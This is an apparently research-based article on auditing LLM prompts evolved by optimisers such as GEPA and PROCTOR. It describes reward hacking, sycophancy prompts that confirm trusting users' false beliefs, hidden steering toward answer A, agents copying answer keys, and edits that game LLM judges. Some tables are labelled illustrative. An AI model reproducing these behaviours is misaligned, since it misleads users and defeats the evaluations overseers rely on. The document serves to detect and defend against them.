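In GEPA and EvoPrompt, the search can only select prompts that a language model has written, so the model's prior shapes the candidates before any are scored. A string with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ won't turn up among a few thousand proposals. GEPA's model also has to describe the task and explain useful strategies. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA's prompts often contain detailed declarative instructions, whereas earlier searches had gained mainly from text that resembled worked examples.

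This protection can weaken during a search. The optimizer model reads earlier prompts before writing new ones, so a strange prompt makes its descendants more likely to be strange. The adversarial prompts in Rainbow Teaming drifted away from ordinary text in this way after many mutations.

Training the optimizer model on the score alone could weaken it further. Patel and colleagues' experiments with RLPrompt, an earlier method, show what can happen. RLPrompt trains a small network inside a frozen language model to write prompts, with accuracy on the task as the reward. The executor model was DistilGPT-2, a very small model, and the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. They also tried adding a penalty for high perplexity. These are the results for prompts of five tokens:

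| Reward | Accuracy | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| Accuracy and a small perplexity penalty | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| Perplexity only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |

The penalty lowered accuracy by ten points and produced more common words, but none of the prompts mentions films, reviews or opinions. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a predictable text can still be meaningless. An optimizer model rewarded for low perplexity could learn to write predictable prompts that don't explain anything.

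The results may exaggerate the danger for current systems. DistilGPT-2 could barely follow instructions, so a meaningful prompt had little advantage over a meaningless one. A modern executor model usually does better when the prompt explains the task, so training is more likely to keep the explanation. But a prompt can still score well if its explanation is incomplete.

### Harmless trivia and a large fall in accuracy

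A prompt in plain English can be both faithful and scrutable, meaning that the auditor has the exact text the model receives and understands its instructions. Neither property guarantees that the model will follow those instructions, or that the text has no other effect.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to find prompts that made a model worse at mathematics. The optimizer model could add information such as trivia, but the prompt could not contradict the task and had to keep everything needed to do it. They tested GPT-5 Mini on the 30 AIME problems from 2025, with five attempts at each.

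The original prompt told the model to answer the question and put its final answer at the end in a fixed format. GEPA's version kept both instructions and added remarks that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% (114 of 150 attempts) to 10% (15 of 150).

When the researchers read the responses, they found that most ended with the placeholder from the format instruction, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, instead of a number. Much of the model's mathematics may still have been right, since the score reflects only the lack of a usable answer in the final line. But a user whose software takes the answer from that line would still get nothing usable.

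Agrawal and colleagues blame the interaction between the distracting facts and a strict format instruction, because the original prompt had the same format and did well. But GEPA also reworded that instruction, from giving the answer "in exactly the format" shown to formatting it "exactly as" the placeholder, which is easier to take literally. Testing the new wording without the distracting facts, and the facts with the old wording, would show which change mattered, but the published account doesn't report either test.

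An auditor might well have deleted the remark about honey as useless, and might even have noticed the ambiguous instruction, but predicting a 66-point drop from the text would have been much harder. An ordinary search would reject this prompt for its low score, but it could keep a similar sentence whose side effects the score doesn't measure.

### Similar wording and unrelated wording

The OPRO experiments of 2023 included instructions that mean nearly the same thing. On the GSM8K test set, Yang and colleagues measured these accuracies with PaLM 2-L:

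| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |

The last line combines the other two and scores worse than either. The test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 1.4 points, and chance can't explain the differences. The researchers placed each line at the start of the model's answer, and the model continued from it as if the line were its own. This probably made the raw pretrained model more sensitive to wording.

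On the same benchmark, scores varied less with text-bison, a Google model trained to follow instructions. Across the same three instructions, they spanned 13.0 points on PaLM 2-L and 6.5 on text-bison. But text-bison was unpredictable on other tasks. On a puzzle about when a person could have visited a place, it scored 64% on the search's training examples with no instruction. When given three sensible explanations of how to solve the puzzle, all similar in content, it scored 42%, 54% and 72%. These figures are rough because the training set held only about 50 examples, but a clear and correct explanation seems to have made the model worse at the puzzle.

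Newer models can also respond strongly to text that shouldn't matter. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable prompts with no connection to the task. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 system prompts based on themes such as a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and a filter rejected any that used words from the task's subject. The five best served as seeds for another 24, and the search repeated this for three rounds.

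With Qwen3.5-27B as the executor too, these prompts averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks. PromptWizard, a method that optimises prompts for the task, averaged 68.0%, and the best of seven general reasoning prompts averaged 60.1%. The gains may come largely from how the model presented its answers. None of the general prompts scored above 34% on MATH-500, where Giummarra and colleagues measured 82.8% for a newer Qwen model of the same size with a one-line prompt. This suggests many answers ran out of space or the marking program couldn't read them. Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish prompts that kept little beyond the output format. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, these did as well as the readable ones (55.2% against 54.4%).

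Their results on steering are harder to explain as formatting. They searched for prompts that would make the model always choose option A, where the prompts could use themes of being first but could not tell it to choose A. With such a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when a prompt directly told it to pick the first answer. Gibberish prompts reached only 56.7%, so the readable content mattered. An alert reader might notice the theme, but a filter that looks for instructions about answer options would miss it.

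Hidden steering failed when the target was more complicated. On GSM8K, Batorski and colleagues tried to make models answer with prime numbers. Their prompts produced primes 14% to 15% of the time on all four models tested, which looks close to the rate without steering. A direct instruction got Qwen3.5-27B to 65.7%. A prompt about something else can push a model towards a simple habit, but a precise rule apparently still needs a written instruction.

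The effects also depended on the executor model. A prompt found for OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K scored 89.7% with that model but only 37.8% with the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. A prompt found for the smaller model scored 53.2% with it. An auditor who tests a prompt on a small model for convenience may therefore learn little about how the prompt affects the deployed model.

None of this repeats OPRO's comparison of near-synonyms on a current model. Batorski and colleagues also cite Hua and others, who attribute some reported sensitivity to strict answer matching, and that fits what happened in several of these experiments. Current models may be better at recognising that two instructions mean the same thing. But the results with GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3.5-27B show that a reader still can't assume irrelevant text has no effect.

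### Predicting a merge from its text

If the wording of a prompt revealed its effect, a program might be able to reject bad prompts without running them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GEPA's merge step in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*. To find out why merging helped GPT-4.1 mini but hurt Qwen3 8B, and whether different settings would fix the problem, they tried three rules for when to merge and three for combining conflicting prompts, on five benchmarks with both models.

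For each of the ten pairs of model and benchmark, at least one of the nine settings beat GEPA without merging, but this is weak evidence that merging helps. If merging made no difference and every result varied independently, the best of nine runs would beat a single baseline run 90% of the time, and this would happen for all ten pairs about 35% of the time. The researchers are also cautious about individual settings, because rerunning the baseline with other random seeds gave standard deviations of roughly 3 to 5 points on the noisier tasks.

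Three of the 90 merge runs scored at least 20 points below the baseline, and the worst lost 35.7 points. In one, the program had joined two full sets of instructions, and Zhao and colleagues think the result was too long and repetitive for the model to follow. In the other two, they think the program had paired a well-developed prompt for one module with an undeveloped prompt for another. They proposed these explanations after the failures. When they reran some of the settings with new seeds, the large losses didn't recur, so the settings alone wouldn't have been enough to predict them.

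The researchers then tried to predict from the text which merges GEPA would accept. GEPA accepts a merged prompt only if it beats both parents on a sample of validation examples. They collected 213 accepted merges and 52 rejected ones and described each by 16 features, including how many words it shared with its parents, how close its meaning was to theirs, and how an LLM judge rated it. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted merge receives a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

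No combination of text features scored above 0.58. With only 52 rejected merges, the standard error around 0.50 is about 0.045, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. A feature based on the prompts' performance on the validation sample reached 0.987, but that feature is nearly the same as the acceptance test, so its score mainly confirms that the calculation works.

Some of the failure probably comes from luck in the acceptance test, which no feature of the text could predict. Merged prompts also resemble each other because both parents survived selection, so there are fewer obvious differences to detect. The result is good evidence against replacing a test run with simple text scores. It is weaker evidence about human readers, since nobody was asked to read the prompts and predict the outcome. Someone who knew the task might notice a contradiction that a similarity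 score misses.

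## How to audit an evolved prompt

An audit has to combine reading the prompt with testing it. Reading can reveal an exploit but not how often the model will act on it, and tests detect changes only in behaviours that someone thought to measure. A reasonable audit has five steps.

1. Read each change between a parent prompt and its child, along with any code or tool permissions that evolved with it.
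2. Shorten the prompt by ablation until only text that affects the score remains.
3. Sanitise the prompt and measure again.
4. Test behaviour with measures that the search never used.
5. Apply fixed checks, such as limits on edits, scans for new tool instructions and cases that no honest system can pass.

The fixed checks come last because they reveal the least about the prompt's meaning. They take almost no compute, so a developer can also run them on every edit during the search. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on one system. The evidence for sanitising comes from the three settings that Biddulph and Carroll built, and most of the evidence for fixed checks comes from Wahi's private systems.

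### Reading the change from parent to child

A finished prompt doesn't show what the search deleted. When Wahi's search deleted correct tax rules to match a wrong label, someone who read only the final prompt would have had no reason to expect any tax rules. Comparing the final prompt with its parent line by line shows the deletion. GEPA records the parent of each candidate, so an auditor can make this comparison for every accepted revision. A merged prompt needs to be compared with both of its parents.

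It is hard to tell whether an added rule reflects real expertise or memorised answers. Suppose a contract prompt gains a rule that no term may exceed 24 months. Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. The limit would pass this test if it came from a professional standard, but not if the optimizer model had inferred it from three failed contracts that happened to exceed it. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out where the rule came from.

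Copied text is easier to find. Wahi's reviewing model checks for roughly ten or more consecutive words from a training case, and for names or other identifiers that appear in only one case. An added example must use placeholders for names and dates, recreate a pattern instead of quoting a case, and state the principle behind the right answer. The review could still miss a paraphrased answer.

The auditor should also compare the final prompt with the seed. Wahi points out that a limit on each revision doesn't limit the total change, so many small edits can eventually store a lot of information about the test cases. Each new rule may look reasonable when a prompt is compared only with its parent, even if the full list is clearly a record of past failures.

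The position of a rule can matter as much as its wording. One of Wahi's prompts had an early instruction to read a reference file, which the agent couldn't do without file tools. The optimizer model added a rule further down against using the tools when they were missing, which fixed two of the four cases that had timed out. A rule with nearly the same content, placed above the original instruction and marked as taking priority, fixed all four. An auditor who reads only the added lines could assume the first rule worked.

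Many searches now change more than the prompt. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four evolution methods, including GEPA, on two agent programs. With MiniSWE, the search could edit the agent's source code. With Codex, it could change prompts, skills, configuration and the programs that coordinate the agent's work. When a search can change configuration, one line that opens a folder to the agent may matter more than a page of new instructions. Wahi similarly argues that a short edit granting file access is more than a text change if its main effect is to expose an answer key. The auditor should therefore compare what the parent and the child can each read, write, run and contact, using a list for each.

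Evolved code takes longer to review, and it can do harm without containing anything that looks harmful. The evolved workflow that made an agent more willing to write malicious code simply attempted each task several times and picked one result. Reading the changes catches deletions, copied cases and new permissions, but it can't reliably show how the model will respond.

### Shortening the prompt by ablation

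Evolved prompts collect text that does nothing for the score. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method for removing such text because it distracts a reader from the instructions that matter. Their post doesn't describe the method in detail, but a simple version deletes one part of the prompt, runs the model again and records the change:

```
effect of part i = score(full prompt) − score(prompt without part i)
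```

If deleting a part barely changes the score, the program leaves it out and tests the next part on the shorter prompt. Testing the parts in sequence also removes duplicates without losing the instruction they share. If two sentences give the same instruction, deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting the second after the first lowers the score.

Deleting each part of a prompt in turn and retesting can take a lot of computation. With 20 parts and 300 examples, it takes 6,000 runs, nearly as many as GEPA's whole HotpotQA search with Qwen3 8B. The results are also noisy. If a deletion changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the test can't reliably detect an instruction worth half a point. A program could delete thirty such instructions one at a time and lose 15 points without any single test clearly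 showing a loss. The auditor therefore also needs to compare the final shortened prompt with the original.

More seriously, ablation keeps only instructions that improve the score. An instruction never to reveal a customer's address has no effect on the score if no test case includes a request for one, so the program will delete it. It will also delete a harmful instruction for a rare situation that the examples leave out. If the situation arises once in a thousand inputs, 300 random examples have only a 26% chance of including it.

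For this reason, the shortened prompt works better as a guide to the original than as a replacement. An auditor can read the short version first to see which instructions produce the score, then check the deleted text for protections to restore and instructions that might do harm elsewhere. If the developer deploys the long version, the model still receives the text that was deleted from the short one.

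### Sanitising the prompt and measuring again

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to remove the parts of each evolved prompt that described reward hacking. This generally reduced the hacking rate and lowered the reward that the search had optimised, but raised the true reward, which measured what they actually wanted. The post gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

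Hinted MMLU, which rewards the model for following hints to wrong answers, shows why the two rewards move in opposite directions. These illustrative figures extend the earlier example of a model that can answer 80% of the questions correctly:

| Prompt | Hints followed | Optimised reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 100% | 0.90 | 40% |
| Sanitised, with some hacking left | 20% | 0.50 | 72% |
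| Completely sanitised | 0% | 0.40 | 80% |

A developer who watched only the optimised reward would reject the best of the three prompts, because successful sanitising lowers that reward here. But a harmful edit could lower it too, so the auditor also needs a measure of true performance. Biddulph and Carroll had one because they designed the flaws themselves.

They also claim in their abstract that sanitising preserves legitimate gains. A rise in true performance isn't enough to show this. In the table, accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, but that only restores the model's accuracy from before the search. To show that the search found something useful, the sanitised prompt has to beat the seed prompt as well as the unsanitised one.

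In a few cases, the sanitising model removed the main description of the hack but left phrases that still caused some hacking. The prompts hacked less than before, but they didn't stop. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* describes three ways this happened:

- The prompt still contained examples of the hacking behaviour, which the executor model could imitate.
- In Hinted MMLU, the line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the answer from a fake grading script more often.
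- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience.

The jargon case is a good reason to shorten a prompt before sanitising it. The shortening method removed a style section containing the same jargon from the published sycophancy prompt. The jargon probably added nothing while the prompt had an explicit rule about whose beliefs to support, but without that rule, similar wording could still push the model in the same direction. This advantage is plausible, but Biddulph and Carroll did not test shortening and sanitising together.

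They think a careful person could notice most leftovers, since each search produces only one prompt to inspect. That seems right for mentions of the grading script, which are odd in an exam. The jargon is harder to spot because it looks like a matter of tone.

### Measures the search never used

An auditor can test a prompt on new inputs, with a new evaluator, or both. Wahi distinguishes these because they expose different problems:

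| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same evaluator | Memorised cases and lucky selection | A shortcut that works on any input |
| Same inputs, new evaluator | Wording that pleases only the first evaluator | Rules that fit only those inputs |
| New inputs, new evaluator | Both kinds of problem | Errors that both evaluators share |

Adding LLM judges doesn't guarantee independent scores, because the judges can all favour long answers or familiar phrases and so agree on the same mistake. Wahi recommends testing whether an exploit that works on one judge also works on the others. Database checks, software tests and expert review are more likely than extra LLM judges to fail in different ways.

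A higher average can also hide losses on individual tasks. In all sixteen comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the evolved agent solved some tasks that the original never had, and failed on others that the original had solved at least once. In one comparison, on simulated banking tasks, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points. Over eight attempts per task, the number of tasks solved at least once rose from 53 to 56 out of 97, with thirteen tasks gained and ten lost.

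Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so an unchanged agent would also gain and lose tasks in a second test. Testing the original agent twice would show how many gains and losses to expect from chance alone. The auditor can then examine the tasks with the largest drops.

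Wang and colleagues did this for 22 tasks whose success counts had changed substantially, nine of them for the worse. In four of the nine, details such as dates or product conditions didn't match the evidence or the task. In three others, the agent stopped before finishing the work or handing it over properly. A developer who saw only the average would have missed these failures, and few would be easy to predict from the text of an edit.

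For a rare harm, the number of tests limits what an auditor can conclude. If none of 300 tests shows the harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the standard 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tests. A 1% rate may be acceptable for a formatting error but not for dangerous medical advice.

### Fixed checks on each edit

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the search among four language-model agents. A critic diagnoses failed training cases, an optimizer writes an edit, and a reviewer grades the text of that edit. None of these has access to files or tools. Only a fourth agent, the orchestrator, can run tests and change the prompt. An edit *p* to the current prompt *S* has to satisfy two conditions:

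```
apply p only if   M(p) = 1  and  T(p) = 1
keep p only if    R(S with p) ≥ R(S)
```

M is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the reviewer approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The reviewer can't overrule a failed mechanical check. There are four such checks:

- **Example limit.** An edit may add at most one worked example.
- **Edit limit.** It may change at most two instructions, or five if the critic has found that the prompt needs restructuring.
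- **Tool scan.** The added text must not match known phrases that tell the model to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
- **Format check.** The program must still be able to read the prompt, and the required output format must be unchanged.

These rules make edits easier to review, but each has a gap. One instruction can be a sentence or an entire rubric, so the edit limit doesn't restrict how much text changes. The tool scan misses requests worded in unfamiliar ways, and a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

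PROCTOR also sets aside a fifth of any suite with at least 20 cases before the search starts. The agents that write and review edits never receive these held-out cases, and the orchestrator receives only the overall pass rate. It raises a warning if the training score rises while the held-out score doesn't. On the largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence.

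The 11.1-point training gain comes to nine cases, and the 10.5-point held-out gain comes to two. One held-out case would have been a gain of 5.3 points and three would have been 15.8, so 10.5 was the closest possible match to the training gain. If only two held-out cases changed, both would become passes by chance a quarter of the time. The result is consistent with a real improvement but is weak evidence for one. Wahi's other held-out sets have just four to eight cases each, which is too few to detect much besides a collapse.

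PROCTOR's last defence is the canary case, which has a reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi got the idea from the contract case about a full stop, which had exposed the agents that copied cached answers. A developer can plant such a case and investigate whenever an agent passes it. This can reveal that an agent had access to the answer key, even if nobody knows how it got that access.

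One canary won't always be enough. An agent that copies answers on a random half of the cases has a 50% chance of avoiding a single canary and a 12.5% chance of avoiding three. A more selective agent could avoid them all, and a badly written canary could raise a false alarm. Wahi advises reporting canary results separately from the quality score. Canaries should also stay out of the training cases. Otherwise, the optimizer model may treat an honest failure as something to fix and write a rule that produces the absurd answer.

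### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Across ten suites and roughly fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The details don't fully support Wahi's description of each of these as a corrupted or harmful change that the system stopped. Both rejections for too many examples came from a mismatch between two rule files. The agents' instructions allowed three examples and four instruction edits, while the mechanical checks allowed only one example and two edits. The rejected edits may have been good. A person, not an automatic check, may have caught the placeholder. The impossible case exposed copying in early runs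 that still had file access.

Of the remaining nine edits, the tool scan stopped three, and six were reversed after testing. In the worst of the six, the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the smallest suite, which has nine cases, that would be a drop from eight passes to three. All six had passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer had approved them, so rerunning the tests was the most useful protection. The count excludes any harmful edits that went unnoticed.

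Retesting also has a limit. R depends on the same evaluator that guides the search, so the edit that added boilerplate to raise a judge's score would easily have met the second condition. The mechanical checks don't check for such boilerplate, and new cases scored by the same judge would probably have shown a gain too, so only the reviewer might have objected.

That reviewer is an LLM judge reading text that another model wrote to pass its review, which Wahi calls the most uncomfortable property of the design. After a rejection, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and has access to the earlier objections, so the third version may be better or may just suit the reviewer better. PROCTOR also has no mechanical remedy for some errors by the judges that grade the agent's work. In one contract, the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not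 flagging a stray semicolon instead.

### An audit of the sycophancy prompt

The evolved prompt from Targeted Sycophancy tells the model to confirm the false beliefs of trusting users and reject those of sceptical ones. For illustration, suppose an auditor tests it on 100 users of each kind, who each ask about a false belief. Every answer either confirms or rejects the belief. The reward is the average of the share of trusting users whose belief is confirmed and the share of sceptical users whose belief is rejected.

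| Version | False ideas confirmed, trusting users | False ideas confirmed, sceptical users | Reward | Users told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Evolved | 92 | 4 | 0.94 | 52% |
| Shortened | 90 | 4 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Sanitised, jargon left in | 22 | 6 | 0.58 | 86% |
| Shortened, then sanitised | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 97% |

The auditor first compares the evolved prompt with its parent and finds a new step that sorts users by how trusting they are. The saved transcripts show that the optimizer model added this step after seeing high rewards for answers that confirmed trusting users' beliefs. The auditor now knows the prompt's purpose but not how well it works.

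Shortening the prompt removes the rules on bold type, greetings and tone, and the reward barely changes. The two lists of signs and the opposite responses remain. The short version is mainly about sorting users, while the long version may have looked like a style guide with some odd advice.

The auditor then deletes the sorting rule and the instructions for believers. If the auditor keeps the jargon, the model confirms 22 of the trusting users' false ideas, more than twice as many as under the seed prompt. Without the jargon, it confirms only three, and the reward falls back to 0.50. But 97% of users get a truthful answer, compared with 90% under the seed prompt, so the search found something useful.

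The auditor next runs tests that the search never used. In one, the auditor attaches a trusting history and then a sceptical one to the same question, and counts how often the answer changes. It changes on 88 of 100 questions under the evolved prompt and on two under the sanitised one. The auditor doesn't have to decide which answer is true, so this test would work even for beliefs that are hard to check.

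Another test uses users whose worries are justified, such as someone whose carbon monoxide alarm keeps going off. The published sanitised prompt tells the model to say "There is no scientific evidence..." and to cite stress and fatigue. Every user in the original setting had a false or speculative idea, so that instruction could never do badly there. Of 100 justified worries, the model dismisses 5 under the seed prompt and 40 under the sanitised one. The auditor replaces the fixed phrase with an instruction to weigh the evidence for each claim, then repeats all the tests.

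The fixed checks would do little against the original prompt. It contains two sample replies, so the example limit would reject an edit that added both at once, but the optimizer model could add them one at a time. The prompt requests no tools and leaves the output format unchanged. A held-out set scored with the same reward would show a large improvement. A canary case, such as one in which a trusting user believes a kettle transmits their thoughts, would raise an alarm when the model agreed. Half the cases already work like canaries, because they reward an answer that no honest system would give. An auditor who knew this would be suspicious of any reward far above 0.50.

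### Human and model reviewers

On the suite of 100 cases, the critic, optimizer and reviewer used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the tests used about 45 million. A model can therefore review every edit with a tiny fraction of the tokens used by the search. A person who spent ten minutes on each of fifty edits would need more than eight hours. Reading only the final prompt is much quicker and takes few resources compared with the testing.

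The PROCTOR record gives a rough idea of how many harmful edits a model reviewer misses. If each of the fifty or so iterations ended with one approved edit, about 12% of the approved edits were harmful, counting only those that lowered the score. Wahi doesn't report the number of approvals, so this is a guess.

Model reviewers also have known weaknesses with code, which matters when the search can rewrite an agent's program. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. Its review praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had detected the faulty code but misclassified it as a safety feature, so telling it to look harder might not help. In another case, a judge gave 4 for robustness to a service that claimed memory in a busy loop and never released it, while the human expert gave it 1.

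Wahi proposes splitting the judge's work among four roles. One model lists the facts without scoring them, one argues for a high score, one looks for serious defects, and one decides. A confirmed defect would automatically limit the score, however persuasive the argument for a high score. Wahi hasn't tested this design, and warns that debate can make models more confident without making them more accurate.

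People have different weaknesses. They get tired, they may accept a plausible explanation for a bad edit, and they can't be expected to foresee that a remark about honey will help to ruin a model's answers. But they are more likely to question the goal itself, such as whether an assistant should ever treat trusting users differently, while a model reviewer with a fixed rubric may check only whether the instruction is clear and general.

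| | Model reviewer | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Thousands of tokens per edit | Minutes of skilled time per edit |
| Best use | Every edit, every added example | Final prompt, deleted text, permissions, sample outputs |
| Likely blind spots | Persuasive text, tidy but faulty code, errors shared with the optimizer model | Fatigue, plausible excuses, unexpected effects of harmless text |

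This comparison rests on individual cases. Giving people and models the same set of edits, some of them harmful, would show which group catches more of the harmful ones. Review by either group can't replace running the edited prompt.

### A documented audit trail

An auditor can do little of this if the developer kept only the winning prompt. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, May 2026) gives an example of a fuller record. In it, a model screens papers for a systematic review, which collects the studies that bear on a research question. The model decides from each paper's title and abstract whether to include it.

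Susnjak separates the rules of the task from the wording that the search may change. The criteria for including a paper and the input and output fields stay fixed. GEPA can rewrite only the surrounding instructions, such as advice on borderline cases. The same separation would have protected the tax rules in Wahi's contract prompt if the developer had put them in the fixed part.

The scoring rule is also part of the record. A correct decision scores 1, wrongly including a paper scores 0.4, and wrongly excluding one scores 0, because a missed study may never reach the review. The model must also give brief reasons, and a correct decision without them scores only 0.6. This keeps the search from selecting prompts that drop the reasons, though the stated reasons may not be what determined the decision.

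After the search, the developer saves the prompt, loads it into a fresh copy of the program and checks that it makes the same predictions on the held-out papers. The saved file isn't enough by itself, so Susnjak lists what else to keep:

- the fixed criteria, the starting prompt and the source code of the scoring rule
- the version of the data and the exact division into training, validation and held-out sets
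- the names of both models, their settings, the random seeds and the software versions
- the search budget, the traces of the runs and every held-out prediction

This list lacks one item that PROCTOR logs, a line for each iteration with the scores, the number of retries, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. But PROCTOR keeps only a summary of each edit, and an auditor would want the full text.

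Susnjak tested the protocol on one review with 1,194 candidate papers, using a small Qwen model as executor and five random seeds. The best search budget raised F1, which balances finding relevant papers against avoiding irrelevant ones, from 0.840 to 0.848. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.008, so the 95% interval for that gain just includes zero. Doubling that budget brought average F1 below the starting score. The prompt from the smallest budget found the most relevant papers but sent more irrelevant ones on for full reading. It scored slightly higher than the unoptimised prompt when wrongly included papers received a partial credit of 0.4, and slightly lower when they received 0.2. The record lists each type of error separately, so another researcher can repeat this comparison with different priorities.

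Even when the rules are fixed, an auditor still needs to read the rest of the evolved prompt. In one published extract, the fixed criteria ask for studies "focused on predicting defects in a software system". The evolved instructions tell the model to include studies that predict how often code will change or whether a build will fail, which are not obviously defects. These instructions widen the meaning of the criteria without changing their wording. The original reviewers may have read the criteria just as broadly, so a person who knows the field would need to decide whether the broader reading is right.

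A provider can change a model without changing its name, so even a complete record can't guarantee the same behaviour later. After an update, the developer can run the same held-out papers again and compare the results with the saved predictions to see whether the model still makes the decisions that the auditor approved.
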